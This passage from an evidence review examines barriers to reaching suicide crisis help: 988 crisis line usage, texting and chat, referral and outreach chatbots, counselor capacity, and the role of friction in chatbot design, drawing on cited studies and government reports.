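| Finding the service | A three-digit number | Monthly contacts up about 90% in three years | Moderate; advertising and funding also grew |
| Choosing among services | A shorter list | About zero on average, mostly in consumer experiments | Weak; not tested on people in crisis |
| Having to telephone | Text messages | Monthly texts up 260% | Weak; some texters might have called |
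| Forms and eligibility checks | Automatic enrollment in health insurance | Enrollment fell by a third when it ended | Strong, but only for insurance |
| Waiting | A clinician who calls the person | First appointment 33% sooner | Weak; not randomized |
| Cost | Public insurance, awarded by lottery | Untreated depression down more than 60% | Strong |
| Language | Text and chat in Spanish | Monthly Spanish texts up 152% and chats up 399% | Weak; no comparison group |
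| Fear of consequences | A private self-referral chatbot | Referrals of nonbinary people up 179% | Weak; not randomized, and small numbers |

The strongest results are about forms and cost, and they come from ordinary health care. They are more relevant to the treatment a crisis line may recommend than to the call itself.

### A shorter number

GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, compares July 2022, when 988 replaced the old ten-digit number, with September 2025:

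| Channel | July 2022 | September 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 245,905 | 460,264 | 87% |
| Texts | 33,279 | 119,747 | 260% |
| Online chats | 75,441 | 92,936 | 23% |

Growth has continued since then. *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), from the American health policy research organization KFF, reports that contacts in March 2026 were 15% higher than a year earlier.

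The shorter number explains only part of the increase. Officials told GAO that advertising, natural disasters and high-profile suicides had also brought in contacts. On the other hand, 988 started in mid-July 2022, so the baseline month already includes some of its effect.

Phone service improved despite the extra calls. Counselors answered about 83% of calls in July 2022 and 90% in September 2025, and the average monthly wait never exceeded 39 seconds. The federal government had put about $1.5 billion into the program, so these results reflect both a shorter phone number and more people to answer calls. A one-touch call button in a chatbot makes calling easier but doesn't add counselors.

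Many people still don't know about the 988 crisis line. *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* cites two national surveys from 2023. In April, 18% of adults had heard of the new number. Two months later, a survey that first described the service found that 42% had heard of it, so the wording probably explains part of the difference. In the second survey, 6% of people in serious distress had used 988 for themselves, compared with 0.2% of those with no distress. Both surveys are old, but they suggest that the line was reaching the people it was meant for, though only a small share of them.

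### Did 988 reduce deaths?

AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes a study by Vishal Patel and colleagues. They used death records from 1999 onward to project how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide between July 2022 and December 2024 if earlier trends had continued. They projected 39,901 deaths, and the actual number was 35,529, which is 11% lower.

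Several comparisons support the idea that 988 contributed to the drop in deaths. Deaths were 18.2% below the projection in the ten states where answered calls rose most (by 146%), and 10.6% below it in the ten where calls rose least (by 24%). The drop was only 4.5% among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line. Young people in England, which had no comparable change, saw no similar drop.

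But the comparison between states also suggests that much of the decline had other causes. If we draw a straight line through the two groups' results, deaths would have been about 9% below the projection even in a state where calls hadn't risen. This estimate is very rough because it rests on two points, but most of the 11% decline may have little to do with additional calls. In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, who studies mental health policy at Syracuse University, also objected that states where more people call 988 may be investing more in other kinds of prevention.

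More recent figures are less encouraging. According to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026), suicide deaths at all ages rose by nearly 250 in 2025 while contacts with 988 kept growing. The increase was only about 0.5%, and deaths might have risen more without 988.

### Text and chat

Texts and chats, whose users tend to be young, made up 32% of contacts with 988 in September 2025. In 2021, Madelyn Gould and colleagues analyzed surveys of people who used 988's online chat and found that most were young and female, and 84% had current or recent suicidal thoughts. Texts and chats made up a larger share of contacts with the line's service for LGBTQ+ young people, at 38% in June 2025. The government closed that service the following month. Congress has since restored the funding, but as of March 2026 officials were still working to bring the service back.

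Some people who text would otherwise have called, so the 260% increase doesn't measure how many new people the channel reached. But calls also rose, which suggests that texting did more than replace phone calls.

Counselors spend longer on written conversations than on calls. In September 2025, the average conversation took 14 minutes by phone, 30 by chat and 53 by text. Some counselors handle several written conversations at once, which makes up for some of the extra time. Waits also vary more for written conversations than for calls. The monthly average wait for a text reply ranged from 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes.

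Users of the chat service must first complete a short survey that asks for their zip code and whether they are thinking about suicide, among other things. Officials told GAO that shortening the survey was one reason contacts grew.

### Forms, and a chatbot that replaces them

Getting ordinary care involves far more paperwork than contacting a crisis line. In a 2019 survey of insured American adults, Michael Anne Kyle and Austin Frakt found that about one in four had delayed or gone without care because of administrative tasks. That figure relies on people's own explanations, but Mark Shepard and Myles Wagner have stronger evidence from Massachusetts. The state once automatically enrolled low-income people who qualified for free insurance but hadn't chosen a plan. When it stopped, the added step of choosing a plan reduced enrollment by 33%. The people excluded were disproportionately young,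 healthy and poor.

Many people drop out of England's public therapy program, NHS Talking Therapies, even though treatment is free. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that 1.8 million people were referred in 2023, 1.2 million attended a first session, and fewer than 700,000, or less than 40% of those referred, attended a second session, with their assigned therapist. Some of the others will have been ineligible or no longer in need of treatment.

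Patients can refer themselves to this program, usually through a web form. Limbic Access is a chatbot that collects the same information in a conversation. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 services that introduced it with 14 that did not. Referrals rose by 15% in the first group and 6% in the second, so the chatbot may have made referrals about 8% higher than they would otherwise have been.

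The increases were larger for some minorities, at 179% for nonbinary people and 29% for ethnic minorities, according to The Loh Down on Science's radio segment *Bot Therapy*. Nonbinary people are a small share of patients, so a large percentage increase can mean few additional referrals. A plausible explanation is that people who expect judgment prefer to start without a human. In interviews for *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender minority participants also preferred to refer themselves, partly for the anonymity.

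*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* covered 129,400 patients, but its size doesn't make up for the lack of randomization, because services that buy a chatbot may also be improving in other ways, such as advertising or outreach to minorities. All six researchers, Habicht and colleagues, worked for Limbic, which sells the chatbot. More referrals also don't necessarily mean more people get well. In Wigmore's *City academic authors Nature Medicine article*, Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, calls for research on whether easier access leads to good treatment for everyone.

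*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage, Habicht and colleagues, 2023) compared what happened after referral to 21,568 patients who used the chatbot and 43,294 who came by phone, web form, family doctor or other routes. The chatbot's users had shorter waits, dropped out less and recovered more often. These results are promising but similarly limited, because some of the other patients came because a doctor had sent them and may have been less motivated from the start. The researchers adjusted for severity but had no demographic data on that group.

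The chatbot's design is useful regardless of how large its effect is. It first collects the minimum needed for a referral, then asks whether the patient will answer clinical questions. About 97% of patients did, and those who didn't were still referred. Some services also let patients book an assessment directly through the chatbot. If someone indicates a high acute risk, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and alerts the therapy service, according to *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*. A general-purpose chatbot could do much the same for non-urgent care, but only if local services agreed to accept its referrals.

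### Cost, language, choice and fear

The best evidence on cost comes from Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Katherine Baicker and colleagues found that coverage reduced untreated depression by more than 60%. Because a lottery decided who could apply, other differences between lottery winners and losers are unlikely to explain the result. A chatbot that recommends therapy can at least mention free or low-cost services.

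Language affects whether people who call 988 reach a counselor. When an English-speaking caller's local center doesn't answer within about two minutes, 988 sends the call to a national backup center. The Spanish service has no such backup, so its callers keep waiting. Counselors answered 63% of Spanish calls in July 2022 and 84% in September 2025, still below the overall rate. Texts and chats in Spanish have grown quickly since they became available in July 2023, but from only a few hundred a month.

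The case for shorter lists is weaker than it seems. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on the idea, common among psychologists, that too many options stop people from choosing, and found an average effect close to zero. Those experiments mostly involved things like jam and chocolates, and someone in acute distress may find it much harder to compare options, so a short list is still a sensible precaution for them.

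Fear is harder to remove because police visits sometimes end badly. Police often come when someone calls 911, the American emergency number, about a mental health crisis, according to *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, and callers may not know that 988 is a separate service. In a survey mentioned by Scientific American, many respondents worried about forced hospitalization.

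Others are afraid of being labeled mentally ill. In *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, an online survey, the wish to avoid that label was the only significant predictor of chatbot use among distressed people. The effects were small, but people who chose a chatbot to avoid the mental health system may be the hardest to refer to it. They might respond better to "talk to someone tonight" than to "seek professional help", though nobody seems to have compared the two.

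### Calling the user instead

A service can also spare people from making the first call. *Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,131 people who had reported suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire on Spring Health, an employee mental health care platform. Licensed clinicians phoned and emailed all of them and reached 49% within 24 hours. They reached 71% of those with intent, a plan or suicidal behavior.

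People whom the clinicians reached had their first appointment about a week sooner, and 17% of them reported suicidal thoughts again within six months, compared with 23% of the others. Their odds of attending any appointment were 2.37 times as high, but the difference in attendance was at most about five percentage points, because 93% of all participants attended one.

All the researchers worked for Spring Health. People who answer the phone may also differ from those who don't, and although the researchers adjusted for how optimistic people were about treatment, they couldn't rule out other differences. Spring Health offers appointments within two days, and employers typically cover the first sessions, so its clinicians had care to offer when they called. ChatGPT's reviewers have nothing comparable. Still, outreach is worth testing among chatbot users who agree to it in advance, because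 it doesn't require them to act when they feel worst.

### The weakest step

This example follows 1,000 people who disclose suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. It combines measured figures from different settings with assumptions, so it illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't estimate outcomes in any real product.

| Step | Share who get through | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects the risk | 90% | Assumed |
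| The user sees a suitable crisis line | 95% | Assumed |
| The user contacts it | 16.1% | Measured in the Koko trial's control group, from users' own reports |
| A counselor answers | 90% | Measured for calls to 988 in September 2025 |

Multiplying these gives 124 people who reach a counselor. Improving the steps would change that number as follows:

| Improvement | People who reach a counselor |
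|---|---|
| None | 124 |
| Every user whose risk is detected sees a suitable line | 130 |
| Detection is perfect | 138 |
| Counselors answer every call | 138 |
| All three of these | 161 |
| Only the share who contact the line rises, to 20.5% | 158 |

The last row uses the share from Koko's barrier reduction group. If that effect is real, the intervention would achieve almost as much as perfecting everything else.

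A 10% relative improvement has the same effect at any step, but the weakest step matters most because it has the most room for improvement. Detection can improve by only a ninth before it is perfect, while the share of users who contact the line could in principle rise sixfold, though the Dutch trial found that share hard to raise. If only 2.4% of users make contact, the figure Wysa reported, 18 people reach a counselor, and perfecting the other three steps would raise that to only 24.

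The calculation treats everyone who drops out as typical. If a classifier mostly misses people who hide their intent, better detection could help more people in serious danger than these totals indicate.

### When easier access makes people wait

In June and July 2024, advertising campaigns and improvements to 988's text and chat systems brought in a rush of new contacts. Waits grew longer and answer rates fell. Removing one obstacle can therefore create another, because some people who message a crisis line will give up before anyone replies.

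Waits for a counselor grow faster than demand. In a simple mathematical model of a queue, with one counselor and people arriving at random, the average wait is the average conversation length multiplied by *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of time the counselor is busy. The average wait is therefore four times the average conversation length when the counselor is busy 80% of the time, and nine times at 90%. Large centers have much shorter waits because any free counselor can answer, but their waits also rise steeply near full capacity.

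The earlier estimate of 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent is worldwide. Assuming 15% of them are American, that is 270,000 people. At Wysa's rate of 2.4%, about 6,500 of them would contact 988 each week, adding 4% to the roughly 157,000 weekly contacts it received in September 2025. At Koko's rate of 16.1%, about 43,500 would, adding 28%. Some of these people already contact 988, so the real increase would be smaller.

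The channel also affects how many counselors are needed. Answering 43,500 calls of 14 minutes each would occupy about 250 full-time counselors with no breaks. The same number of 53-minute text conversations would occupy about 960, or half that if each counselor handled two at once. Developers who put a text button first because users find texting easier can expect that choice to require more staff.

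Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed described trouble recruiting and keeping 988 counselors because of stress, uncompetitive pay and round-the-clock hours. Officials in one state said that without federal money it would cut its hours and phase out texts and chats. By October 2025, only 12 states had laws that funded 988 through a fee on phone bills, according to *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers*.

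*988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch* (Shastri, 2026) reports a federal budget request of $534.6 million for 2027, when officials expect 11 million contacts. That is about $49 per contact. Google's pledge to crisis lines around the world averages $10 million a year, less than 2% of that request.

Chatbots should still show crisis lines' phone numbers when the lines lack capacity, and the lines should get more funding. Developers could also direct users to the service most likely to answer. 988's administrator already gives states and crisis centers nearly live data on wait times. If it also shared this data with chatbot companies, a banner could show, for example, that texts currently take ten minutes to be answered and calls take less than one.

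### Friction that protects

Some obstacles are worth keeping, because suicidal urges often pass. In a 2016 review of suicide prevention, Gil Zalsman and colleagues found good evidence that making lethal means harder to reach reduces deaths. This is the best argument for chatbots to refuse to give dangerous details. A determined user may find the information elsewhere, but searching gives them time to change their mind and gives others a chance to interrupt them.

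The willingness to ask for help can pass as quickly as a suicidal impulse. A ten-minute delay may save someone who is looking for a way to die, but it may also keep someone who has just found the courage to call from getting help. Developers should therefore make it slower for users to reach means of harm and as quick as possible to reach help. A chatbot can do both by refusing a harmful request and offering a one-touch call to a crisis line.

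*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested chatbots designed to make each exchange harder. Each of the 24 participants wrote texts of 50 to 80 words with six such designs, with an ordinary version of ChatGPT, and with no AI. After each text, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they felt it was their own. Texts written with the ordinary version received an average rating of 2.0.

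| Design | Rise in the sense of ownership |
|---|---|
| The chatbot only asks questions | 2.25 |
| Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 |
| Each reply is one sentence | 1.38 |
| Replies disappear after 15 seconds unless the user unlocks them again | 1.21 |
| The user drafts an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
| The user has to hold down four keys to read a reply | 1.00 |

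Every design made the work more demanding, and on average people took longer with each one than they did writing without AI. The minimum prompt length and the disappearing replies caused the most frustration, and drafting an answer first caused the least. Some participants got around the minimum by padding their prompts with repeated letters. Chen and Gero conclude that friction helps when the effort goes into the task itself and gets in the way when it goes into managing the interface.

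None of the participants was in crisis, so the study can't show how distressed users would respond. But its results suggest which designs to avoid. Someone who can only type "help me" shouldn't have to write 20 words, and a crisis line's number should never disappear. Questions helped participants who were still forming an opinion but annoyed one who already knew what they wanted, and they might also annoy a user who has asked for a phone number. One-sentence replies would keep a referral from getting lost in a long answer. However, participants sent about six messages per task with that design, versus two in the ordinary version, so it could prolong use by someone who is already too attached to the chatbot.

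Break reminders have some support from research on phone use. In 2023, David Grüning and colleagues studied an app called one sec, which makes people pause before they open a distracting app and asks whether they still want to. Users gave up on opening the distracting app 36% of the time. The option to back out mattered more than the delay, which suggests that a reminder should offer something else to do, such as messaging a friend. But these people had installed one sec because they wanted to use their phones less, and a lonely person who wants to keep talking to a chatbot may dismiss the reminder.

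Strict session limits are harder to dismiss, but riskier. They could help someone who has been awake for two nights discussing a delusion with a chatbot, but they could also cut off a teenager who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts. If a conversation shows signs of a crisis, the app should delay the limit until the user has had a chance to contact a person, and keep the crisis line on the screen after the chat closes. The same applies to limits on free use.
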